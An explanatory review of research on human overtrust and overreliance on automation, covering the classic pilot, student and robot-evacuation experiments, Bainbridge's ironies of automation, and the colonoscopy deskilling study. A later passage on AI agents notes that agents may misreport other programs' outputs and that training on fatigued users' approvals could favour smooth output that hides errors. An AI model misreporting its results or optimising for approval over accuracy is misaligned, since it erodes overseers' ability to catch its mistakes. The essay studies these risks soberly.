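# Overtrust in complex automation, and whether more capable AI increases it

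## What overtrust is, and the question about more capable machines

Overtrust in automation means trusting a machine to do more than it can in a given situation. It has long been studied in human factors, the field concerned with how people work with technical systems, because people who overtrust a machine tend not to catch its mistakes. Most of the older research concerns autopilots, alarms and other equipment that follows fixed rules. In 2021, three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) considered what might happen as machines became more advanced, and gave two opposing answers.

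Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, a brief on military AI, wrote that more sophisticated technology "could amplify the inclination to over-trust complex systems", but added that people may be reluctant to trust systems they do not understand. They did not choose between the two, having already warned that the effect of such advances on trust is difficult to predict. Because of this uncertainty, they argued for relying on institutions, whose practices can guard against both too much trust and too little.

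Neither sentence has its own citation. The nearest support for the first comes a paragraph earlier, where the three report that operators who cannot disentangle the factors behind a machine's decision become more likely to accept it without question, citing M. L. Cummings and a paper by Kimberly Jackson and colleagues. That evidence is about opacity, and the inference from opacity to sophistication is their own. They also acknowledge that much of the research they draw on examined automated systems and older expert systems, which carry out scripted tasks under specified rules. Machine-learning systems differ because they extract their own patterns from data.

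The second half also has a source, but it is cited ten pages later. Heather Roff and David Danks argued that a system's ability to learn and adapt could undermine its human teammates' trust. In a shorter commentary on the same research, CSET cites Roff and Danks right beside the claim. CSET also turns the first half into a plain statement that "people already tend to overtrust highly complex systems", without naming anyone in the text as its source.

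The suggestion may still be right, but the 2021 passage offers two conjectures, and the evidence for either has to come from elsewhere. Both failures happen with ordinary automation. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) starts from the observation that operators often under-use automated aids and often rely on them too much.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

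An operator here is anyone who uses or supervises an automated system or acts on its output. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the operator's attitude that the system will help them achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the act of following the system, handing it a task, or leaving its work unchecked.

Lee and See found that some researchers defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and others as the risky act itself. Lee and See objected that these definitions confuse trust with other influences on behaviour, such as workload or self-confidence. To separate these influences, they used a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances permit.

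For example, a hospital nurse might use software that checks each drug dose against the patient's record and shows an alert when the dose looks dangerous. She knows that last month it missed two dangerous doses that a pharmacist later caught (a belief). She has become wary of the software (an attitude) and plans to work out the risky doses by hand (an intention). But when the ward fills up, each calculation takes several minutes, so she skips them. Although she still distrusts the software, she relies on it almost completely, giving every drug that doesn't set off an alert.

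People can also trust automation without relying on it. A colleague on the next ward thinks the software is superb but hardly relies on it, because the ward's rules require him to calculate every dose with a second nurse. Lee and See mention similar cases, in which operators trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

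This affects how to interpret experiments. Konaev and colleagues list the common ways of measuring trust: questionnaires, physiological signals such as brain activity, and behaviour such as taking the system's advice. The wary nurse would score low on trust in a questionnaire but high if trust were measured by how few doses she checked. A study that finds people report less trust in a more advanced machine has not yet shown that they check it more.

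A general inclination to trust machines is also a poor guide to overtrust. Lee and See describe an experiment by Indramani Singh and colleagues in which, when the machine's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, against 18.7% for low scorers. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the scale's name. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further study, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

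### When there is too much of either

Calibration is the match between trust and the system's actual performance. Lee and See picture it as a graph with the system's capability along the bottom and the operator's trust up the side. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, exceeds it above the diagonal (overtrust), and falls short of it below (distrust). A highly trusting operator may therefore be perfectly calibrated if the machine is capable enough.

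The graph shows capability as a single number, which it rarely is. Suppose the nurse's software flags 90% of dangerous doses for adults but only 50% of those for children, and that one dangerous dose in ten is a child's. Overall it flags 86%. A nurse who expects 86% everywhere is right on average but badly overtrusts the software on the children's ward. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacks specificity, because it follows the system as a whole rather than its separate functions. Trust can also lack specificity over time, when it follows the system's long-run record and misses the moments when the system can't handle the situation. They also describe poor resolution, where large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. The definition of overtrust therefore has to include the situation.

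Overreliance is the behavioural counterpart: relying on a system more than its actual performance in the situation warrants. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, likewise treat it as an action, and their example is a programmer who accepts machine-written code that contains a security hole. They describe overreliance as emerging from misaligned trust or expectations. The wary nurse is awkward for that account, since her expectations are accurate and what she lacks is time. (They do say that saving time and reducing workload can influence reliance directly, which fits her better.)

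They report that a looser usage is also common, in which any adoption of a wrong output counts as overreliance. By that standard, a nurse who follows a system that errs once in a million doses overrelies on the day it errs, however sensible it was to follow it. Under the stricter definition, she overrelies only if she should have checked, given how the system performs on cases like that one. Studies differ on which definition they use, and the gap between the two grows as machines improve, because the rare errors that remain are the ones it makes least sense to look for.

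In an earlier paper, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, which they attribute most often to false alarms. False alarms are usually a problem because dangerous events are rare, so even accurate software can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 doses of medication are dangerous, and the software flags all 5 along with 2% of the safe ones. It is right about 98% of all doses, but about 20 of its 25 alerts are false. A nurse who gets these alerts soon starts dismissing them, including the ones that matter. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who work with it, which may lead to both misuse and disuse.

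Two terms describe how an operator comes to rely too much on automation. Complacency is checking an automated system less than the situation requires, usually after it has worked well. Lee and See recount how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground, after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Automation bias is giving an automated aid's output more weight than the other evidence available. Konaev and colleagues use that label for excessive trust in general, but the narrower sense is more useful because experimenters can test it by making the aid's output conflict with the other evidence.

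Either can lead to an error of omission or commission. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the system did not report it. For example, a tenfold overdose sets off no alert, and the nurse gives it. In an error of commission, the operator acts on a wrong instruction or recommendation. For example, the software flags a correct dose as too high, and the nurse reduces it even though the chart in front of her explains the original dose.

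### Six things "sophisticated" can mean

People use "sophistication" to mean at least six different properties, and there is no reason to expect them all to affect trust in the same direction. The 2021 conjecture is worded as if sophistication were a single quantity.

The most obvious reason people might trust a more capable machine more is its reliability, or how often it gets the right result. Lee and See divide the information that supports trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). Reliability is part of performance, and people tend to trust a machine that keeps achieving their goals. Konaev and colleagues suspect that reliability may matter more than any amount of explanation. They cite an American military study in which participants worked with a simulated robotic mule. Trust fell when the mule made errors, and displaying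 information to make it more transparent did not reduce the drop. More reliability should therefore increase trust, but it increases overtrust only if trust rises faster than performance.

Internal complexity is the number of parts, rules and modes inside the system, and the ways they interact. Opacity is the operator's inability to see how the system reached its output. The two often occur together, but a system can have one without the other. For example, a dosing rule that uses only age and weight is simple, but it is completely opaque if the vendor keeps it secret. A complicated system may show the operator exactly which facts led to its output.

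Lee and See argue that when a machine is too complex for operators to understand fully, they fall back on trust to decide whether to rely on it. Trust therefore matters more as complexity grows, but this leaves open how much operators will trust the machine. The literature is divided on the effect of opacity. Konaev and colleagues read Cummings as expecting people to accept systems whose workings they cannot examine. But Lee and See hold that operators tend to trust algorithms they can understand, and Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe definitions of trust in automation whose first stage is a mental model accurate enough to predict what the system will do. If trust requires that kind of understanding, operators should trust an opaque machine less. Reliability may complicate both predictions. In another experiment that Konaev and colleagues cite, on reconnaissance missions with a robot,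 the robot's explanations of its decisions had no significant effect on trust once its ability was high.

A system may also learn and change after people start using it. Roff and Danks expect this to reduce trust in the system, but it can produce overtrust just as easily. The nurse bases her opinion of her software on its record, and if an update changes how it handles kidney patients, that record reflects the earlier version. Her trust may then be too high or too low, and she will not be able to tell which.

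Degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does itself. Software might display a patient's weight, calculate a dose from it, recommend that dose, or set the infusion pump and start it. With each step the nurse has less to do and fewer chances to notice a problem, so her reliance can grow even if her opinion of the machine doesn't change. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) also suggests that reputation and gossip may become more prominent in trust as AI systems take on more autonomous roles, though this is the committee's judgement rather than a measured result.

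The last is apparent competence, the impression of ability that a system gives through its fluency or its likeness to a person. This impression need not match the system's real ability. Ibrahim and colleagues worry about it most in large language models, the text-generating programs behind today's chatbots. These models produce assertive phrasing, citations and orderly structure whether or not the content is true, and because one program will answer on any subject, it can foster what they call an "illusion of universal competence". The effect predates chatbots, and Lee and See cite research showing that people respond socially to computers. Dominant users preferred software with assertive wording, such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred gentler wording.

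These properties are hard to separate. In the study with the robotic mule, participants who had a reliable mule also rated it as more humanlike, likable and intelligent. Real upgrades seldom change one thing at a time. If a hospital replaces its rule-based alert with a learning system that explains its alerts in fluent prose, the new software may also be more accurate, more complex, more opaque and liable to change. If the nurses then check fewer doses, researchers could not tell from that alone which change was responsible, or whether checking fewer doses was a mistake.

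### Four views of what greater capability does

Researchers have taken four broad positions on whether more capable machines increase overtrust. The first is that they do, because operators stop checking a machine that seldom fails and whose workings they cannot follow. The second is that they cause distrust, because people hold back from a system they do not understand or that keeps changing. The third is that relying more on a better machine is reasonable, since it makes fewer errors and so needs less checking. The fourth is that capability matters less than how people design the system, train its operators and organise the work around it.

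## Why people overtrust automation: the mechanisms and the classic experiments

Each of the four views assumes something about why operators stop checking machines. Researchers have proposed four mechanisms. Operators may be saving mental effort, treating the machine as an authority, trying less because they share responsibility with it, or moving their attention elsewhere once it has worked well for a while. Some of these mechanisms require the operator to think highly of the machine, but others can affect someone who thinks poorly of it.

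### Four ways to stop checking

Checking takes effort, and people tend to choose whichever option takes the least thought. Psychologists call them "cognitive misers" for this reason, and Konaev and colleagues trace errors of both omission and commission partly to this habit. An operator starts with a task that requires several pieces of evidence. The machine supplies a single cue that usually agrees with the rest, and after a while the operator uses the cue instead of the evidence. To decide whether a dose is safe, the hospital nurse should look up the patient's weight, kidney function and other drugs. She replaces all of that with a rule: no alert, no problem. The rule is hard to give up because it gives the right answer for nearly every patient. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, an article on airline pilots, described automation bias in these terms, as errors that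 occur when automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". (A heuristic is a rule of thumb.)

People may also defer to a machine because they trust its answer more than their own. Suppose the nurse does work out the dose, and her answer differs from the software's, but she uses the software's anyway. She reasons that it probably used a lab result she hasn't seen, and that programs don't misplace decimal points. Deferring to a better-informed source is often sensible, but her reasoning fails if the software has no such lab result.

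A nurse who is saving effort never sees the conflicting evidence, while a deferential nurse sees it and discounts it. Putting the patient's chart on the same screen as the alert would therefore help the first nurse but not the second. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on a series of experiments, Skitka calls the effort-saving explanation a "short-circuited analysis" and treats deference as a rival explanation. Philosophers still separate the two ideas. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses a "cognitive heuristic account" and an "overtrust account".

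The idea that operators share responsibility with a machine comes from research on social loafing, the tendency to try less hard in a group than alone. Skitka cites experiments by Stephen Harkins and Kate Szymanski, in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for a common object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes. An automated aid may have the same effect as another group member. A nurse who knows that software is also checking for dangerous doses may feel that catching one no longer depends on her, and so look less carefully. If the hospital is counting on her to catch what the software misses, then nobody is checking carefully for those errors.

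Attention matters most when the operator has other work to do. She looks most often at whatever seems most likely to need her. Each time she checks the automated task and finds it in order, she has less reason to check again soon, so she waits longer between checks and misses any failure that occurs in between. Gawron's review of research on complacency, *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019), describes a study by Debra Jones and Mica Endsley of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992. Pilots who failed to monitor their automated systems had most often been distracted by another task. Gawron's example is the 1972 Eastern Air Lines crash near Miami, in which the crew were busy with a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that the plane was descending.

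### How one safe shortcut leads to the next

Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and argued that they overlap and that attention is central to both.

In their model, how closely an operator watches a system depends on the system itself, including how reliable and consistent it is and how much of the task it does; on the operator, for instance her attitude to technology; and on the situation, above all how much other work there is. When these factors combine badly, the operator pays less attention to the system or to the evidence that bears on its output. She may look less often, or look without really taking in what she sees. Her understanding of the situation then starts to become less accurate.

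Usually the machine is right, so nothing bad happens when the operator checks it less. In the model, this starts a feedback loop. She has saved effort without any visible harm, which gives her a reason to check even less next time, and usually nothing goes wrong then either. Psychologists call this learned carelessness. A visible failure lowers her trust and makes her more watchful.

However, a good machine rarely errs, so its users have few chances to learn that they should check it. If the nurse's software errs once in 1,000 doses, 999 of her experiences suggest that checking is unnecessary, and at most one suggests otherwise. If the software misses a moderate overdose and the patient recovers, she may never learn of the error.

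Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. This is unsurprising given the loop, because ordinary practice consists mostly of uneventful runs. They also found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as they normally do in expert work.

Victor Riley's experiments, which Gawron summarises, show that people can keep relying on automation even when it fails. Undergraduates had to correct the position of a drifting marker while sorting characters into letters and numbers, and they could hand the sorting to an automated system. The proportion who used the system did not fall after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing. But only 35% of the students used their system under normal conditions, and 50% when the workload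 was high, so they did not overuse automation in general.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. An experiment in Skitka's report supports most of this. She had 144 students fly simulated flights, alone or in pairs, with an automated aid that sometimes gave wrong instructions and sometimes missed events. Neither a second person nor an on-screen reminder to verify reduced the errors. Perhaps the second person did not help because each member of a pair tried less hard, but the experiment did not measure effort.

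Students who were explicitly taught about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.84 for those who had the usual training. They were no better at noticing events that the aid had missed. So training can reduce errors of commission, though Parasuraman and Manzey are right that it cannot prevent them, if by "prevent" they mean eliminate.

The evidence on personality is less consistent. Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues gave 40 undergraduates the complacency scale that Singh and colleagues had used. Gawron reports that high scorers were worse at monitoring, the opposite of what Singh's group had found. Until someone explains the conflict, the scale is a poor basis for choosing operators.

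### Constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people took part in two experiments using a simplified flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine failed to detect.

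For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. The switching routine therefore caught about 72% on average, the same as the average of the two constant levels, so the groups differed in how consistent the routine was.

After about 20 minutes, people with the variable routine detected 82% of its failures, whereas people with a constant one detected only 33%. Parasuraman and colleagues showed that people miss more failures when a machine behaves the same way for long stretches. They did not set out to trace how detection changes across many levels of reliability.

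They then gave people the same monitoring task with nothing else to do. Detection was very efficient, and it made no difference whether the routine's reliability was constant or variable.

This result counts against the simplest explanation of complacency, that people miss failures because they believe the machine is infallible. Someone who believed that would have little reason to watch the gauges even with nothing else to do. An explanation based on attention fits better. People lose almost nothing by watching the gauges when they have no other task, but when they also have to steer the plane, watching the gauges takes attention away from steering. The result also fits the explanation that people are saving effort, since doing one task is less tiring than doing three, and the experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

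The routine failed far more often than most equipment in real use, missing at least one malfunction in eight. Researchers also dispute whether the participants were wrong to look away, given their other tasks.

### The pilots and the false fire alert

The best-known evidence that professionals rely too much on automation comes from a simulated flight experiment with 25 pilots, published in 1998 by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. The pilots were trained on "glass cockpits", in which computer displays replace most of the dials. Konaev and colleagues mistakenly credit the experiment to *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, a 1999 paper by Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick. Aviation Today (2000) reported that the participants in that study were 80 student volunteers. All three researchers co-wrote both papers, which may explain the mix-up.

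The researchers gave the pilots opportunities to make both kinds of error. To test for errors of omission, they had the automation load some information incorrectly, such as a new altitude or radio frequency, without warning. A pilot who compared the displays with air traffic control's instructions would have noticed. According to Konaev and colleagues, the pilots missed 55% of these and other automation failures.

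To test for errors of commission, the researchers triggered an automated alert that an engine was on fire. The other engine readings were normal, and nothing else suggested a fire. Every pilot who faced the alert shut the engine down.

Shutting down the engine may have been the right decision, despite the 100% error rate. Konaev and colleagues credit this objection to Igor Mikolic-Torreira. They describe the simulated aircraft as a Boeing 747, which has four engines and can keep flying after losing one. A needless shutdown is therefore a nuisance, while ignoring an engine fire could destroy the plane.

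The objection is strong because a pilot could notice the normal readings, conclude that the alert is almost certainly false, and still be right to act on it. Let p be the probability that the fire is real, given the alert and the normal readings, C the harm from a needless shutdown, and L the harm from leaving a burning engine running. Shutting down is the better choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/(C + L). If ignoring a real fire is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless shutdown, the pilot should shut the engine down whenever the chance of a real fire is above about 0.1%. In a single-engine jet, which Konaev and colleagues suggest as a fairer test, a shutdown is itself dangerous, so C is much closer to L and the pilot needs much better evidence of a fire.

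Konaev and colleagues reply that the result still supports automation bias, because every participant shut the engine down even though the other indicators were normal. This isn't convincing on its own, because prudent pilots would all have shut the engine down too.

The pilots' memories are better evidence. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots, when describing how they made their decisions, tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that had never appeared. A pilot who had weighed the normal readings and acted out of caution should remember that they were normal. The false memories suggest that some pilots treated the alert as conclusive and assumed the expected cues were there, although the memories could also have formed later, as pilots tried to justify what they had done.

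The objection also doesn't apply to the errors of omission, because flying to the wrong altitude is not prudent. Two findings therefore still stand. Professional pilots missed more than half of the automation's silent failures, and some remembered evidence that wasn't there. The unanimous shutdown shows only that pilots obey fire alerts, as airlines presumably want them to.

The researchers also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, regardless of this attempt, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This fits the idea that people try less when they share responsibility with a machine. But the researchers found the pattern only after the fact, and careful pilots may simply both check more and describe themselves as accountable.

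Konaev and colleagues also report that more experienced pilots were less likely to detect automation failures, which the researchers attribute to complacency that builds up while a system keeps proving reliable. This is what we would expect from the feedback loop. But with only 25 pilots, experience is hard to separate from age or from the aircraft they were used to flying.

### The same events with and without an aid

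The pilot study does not show how many of the missed failures were due to automation, because some people would have missed a wrong altitude anyway. To find out, researchers need to compare people who face the same events with and without an automated aid, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did with their students.

According to Skitka's report to NASA, the 80 undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events in total.

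Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told them that the aid was not completely reliable and that the gauges and map were always correct. The aid failed to announce six events, and on six other occasions it gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or map.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without an aid missed only 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The events were easy to spot, so having an aid caused the extra misses.

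Students followed the aid's wrong instructions even more often, on an average of 3.92 of the six occasions (65%). Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. Prudence might excuse the pilots but not the students, who knew that the gauges were always right and that ignoring the aid would have no serious consequences. However, they were taking part for course credit and obeying the aid was also harmless, so some may have decided that checking wasn't worth the trouble.

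The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but on average they guessed about 81%, and they underestimated the correctness of its instructions by almost the same amount. Like the wary nurse, they relied too much on an aid they did not overtrust. They gave these estimates after seeing some of its mistakes, though, so they may have trusted it more during the flights. A student who thinks the aid is right four times out of five may still not want to do the work of checking it every time.

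Students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often tended to make fewer errors. The correlations were modest, at −0.35 for omission errors and −0.44 for commission errors. At one point Skitka says the opposite, that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but her own figures contradict this.

A stronger correlation supports the idea of shared responsibility. The more students agreed that the aid had let them offload responsibility for the tasks, the more errors they made, with correlations of 0.44 for omission and 0.66 for commission. But students who have just relied on an aid for an hour will probably say that it took some of the responsibility, whatever their reason for relying on it. To show that offloading responsibility caused the errors, an experiment would have to change people's sense of responsibility, and the attempt to do this with pilots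 had no significant effect.

Despite these errors, students with the aid performed better overall. They responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. Whether the aid is worthwhile depends on which events matter most. Few people would accept it if the 12 were engine fires and the 88 were routine radio calls.

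### Following a robot that had already erred

In the cockpit experiments, people could ignore the other evidence by not looking at it. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) made the conflicting evidence hard to miss and let some participants see the machine fail first.

In the main experiment, a robot led each of 26 participants to a meeting room to fill in a survey, and for half of them it navigated badly on the way. While each participant worked behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarm. When participants came out, the robot directed them away from the route they had come in by, contradicting an ordinary emergency exit sign. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

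The researchers then tried more obvious failures with small numbers of people. Alan Wagner, Jason Borenstein and Ayanna Howard described the results in a column for Communications of the ACM. In one version, on the way to the room, a staff member apologised, said the robot had broken down again and told the participant how to get there without it. Some people still followed it in the emergency. Across all the versions, 95% of participants either followed the robot or stayed beside it. That figure somewhat overstates their obedience, since those who stayed beside it in the smoky corridor may have been confused.

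Afterwards, most participants said they followed the robot because they felt it knew more than they did, or because they thought nobody would or could have programmed it to lead people astray. This is the clearest sign of deference to authority in any of these experiments. But participants may have been deferring partly to the university. The researchers had told them the robot would guide them, and they could reasonably assume that no researcher would lead them into a fire. The experiment also doesn't show how many would have followed a stranger who pointed the same way.

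People also go along with robots they find suspicious. The same column describes an experiment by Serena Booth and colleagues in which a robot waited outside a locked dormitory and asked people to let it in. Of the 15 participants who thought it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in anyway, so confidence that the robot was safe can't have been their reason.

The evacuation result is surprising partly because the same laboratory had found in past experiments that a single mistake could cause a large loss of trust (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016). The researchers then tested ways to repair trust in a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants. The robot apologised, promised to do better, or gave additional reasons to trust it. Each method could restore trust if the robot used it when asking people to trust it again, but not if it did so straight after the mistake.

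One possible explanation is that people have less time to think in a real corridor with smoke and a fire alarm than in a simulation. Konaev and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to overtrust a machine's recommendations in emergencies, even when other indicators suggest it is wrong. Another is that the people in the corridor had lost trust in the robot but followed it anyway because it was the most conspicuous indication of where to go.

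## The argument that more capable systems make overtrust worse

The robot in the smoky corridor was a poor guide, and people followed it anyway. Researchers who expect overtrust to grow with capability worry more about good machines. A machine that often fails keeps reminding its operator to check it, and every improvement takes away some of those reminders. Different authors supply different pieces of the argument. In its strongest form, it runs:

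1. A more capable system errs less often, so its operator gets less practice at noticing errors.
2. The errors that remain look more like correct output.
3. The system's reasoning is harder to inspect.
4. Checking an output costs more, or needs skills the operator lacks.
5. When the system does well at one task, people trust it more at other tasks, including some it does badly.
6. Operators who stop doing a task themselves lose the skill they would need to check it.

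Therefore, people will overtrust more capable systems more.

Of the six claims, only the claim that trust spreads from one task to another is directly about what the operator believes, and so about overtrust. The other five are about the operator's ability to check the system. Suppose the hospital replaces the nurse's dose-checking software with a system that reads the whole patient record and writes a paragraph justifying each dose. She may need ten minutes to check a paragraph, and she may have forgotten how to work out a dose for a child with failing kidneys. She could then be unable to catch the system's mistakes even if she thought it was mediocre.

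### Why better machines are harder to check

The classic argument comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Designers there automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge thought people could not keep watch over an automated system. She cited research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their eyes on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and operators don't monitor a system well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Having them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

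A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank has a slow leak, the controller keeps opening the inlet valve to hold the level steady, so the level gauge looks normal until the valve is fully open. A cruder controller would let the level drop, and someone might notice. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

Bainbridge's most general point was that managers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. The computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster, so the operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the operator's judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it may not be good enough to check it, and Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task". She argued that if operators must follow the details,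 the computer has to use methods and a pace that people can follow, even when better methods exist.

Bainbridge's point is too pessimistic for some tasks, because people can often check an answer they couldn't have produced. A nurse who couldn't draw up a rota for 40 staff can still see when one puts her on two wards at once. The point applies to tasks where checking takes about as much ability as doing them.

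Opacity makes it harder for operators to recognize bad advice. Konaev and colleagues cite Cummings for the claim that people accept recommendations whose reasoning they can't examine. Cummings wrote in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), citing her own 2004 work, that automation bias is a particular problem when there are many options and little time, as in planning a route in an emergency. The software is also "brittle", meaning it can give misleading advice in situations its designers did not foresee. An operator who sees only the finished route cannot tell whether the current emergency is one of those situations.

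The reasoning is plausible, but the main experiment that Cummings cites, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, doesn't test it. In that study, 39 of 40 students made errors of commission, meaning that they followed at least one wrong instruction. Cummings takes this to mean that they "almost always" followed wrong instructions, but the figure doesn't measure how often each student did so. Opacity wasn't the students' problem either, since the correct readings were on the screen in front of them.

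Opacity can also lead an operator to err in either direction. If she can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, she may accept or reject nearly all of them, depending on what she already thinks of the machine.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out many steps of a task with little human direction. They describe how the job of checking AI output has grown. Older AI systems produced a single prediction or risk score. A chatbot produces long text or code that may have no single right answer to check it against. An agent also makes plans, produces intermediate results and acts on other software, all faster than anyone can meaningfully review. It may also misreport another program's output, and later steps then build on the mistake.

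Many agents ask their users to approve actions as they go. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also suspect a feedback loop. Developers often train systems on human approval, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, so training could favour smooth output and make errors harder to spot. Mitchell and colleagues propose this mechanism but do not measure it.

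They cite a finding by Yin and colleagues that work to improve models' reasoning also made the models more likely to invent tools or misuse real ones. This complicates the argument's first step, because it means a system can become more capable overall while making more errors of a particular kind.

Their paper argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Their first reply is that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This shows that the new job is harder, but people do learn hard jobs. Their second reply, that agents are changing so fast that people may not have time to adapt, is better. A user who has learned where last year's agent goes wrong may check the wrong things in this year's.

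The slogan goes further than their evidence, much of which comes from people who used AI to do a task. For example, they cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. If those writers lost any skill, they lost it by handing over the writing, and someone who checked essays all day might keep it.

### Do people lose the skill?

Bainbridge expected operators to lose skill when machines took over their work. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Because physical skills fade without use, an expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a novice when she takes over. She will also be taking over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first people to supervise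 automated plants were relying on skills they had gained by running plants by hand, and that their successors would never have those skills.

The best-known measurement of such a loss with modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined the work of 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

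In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a trial, it came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the software available, to allow time for the doctors to get used to it.

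The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. However, the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind (0.062 per patient before and 0.063 after), so they may mostly have missed less serious growths.

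Nobody assigned the doctors at random to use AI or go without it, so something else may have changed between autumn and winter. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study, and it lists time trends, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

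The researchers told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that the drop was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. This surprised them because they had assumed experienced doctors would be less affected. Part of the difference could be chance, since a centre that happened to have an unusually good autumn would probably have had a worse winter anyway.

Other doctors disputed what the drop means. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter named after the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguished automation bias from what they call skill reallocation. A doctor who can rely on software to spot growths may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They regard this as unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software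 is off or wrong.

An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre put one side of the debate more bluntly: "who cares if more cancer is identified". In 20 randomised trials, AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points, which seems to more than offset a six-point loss. But in their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, the Polish researchers noted that deskilling may also have affected the comparison groups in such trials. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 28% of patients before AI arrives, then in 30% with AI and 22% without it. Comparing the last two rates in a trial would suggest that AI added eight points, although the doctor's detection rate rose by only two from its original level. The researchers also said that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses and that it could not settle the matter.

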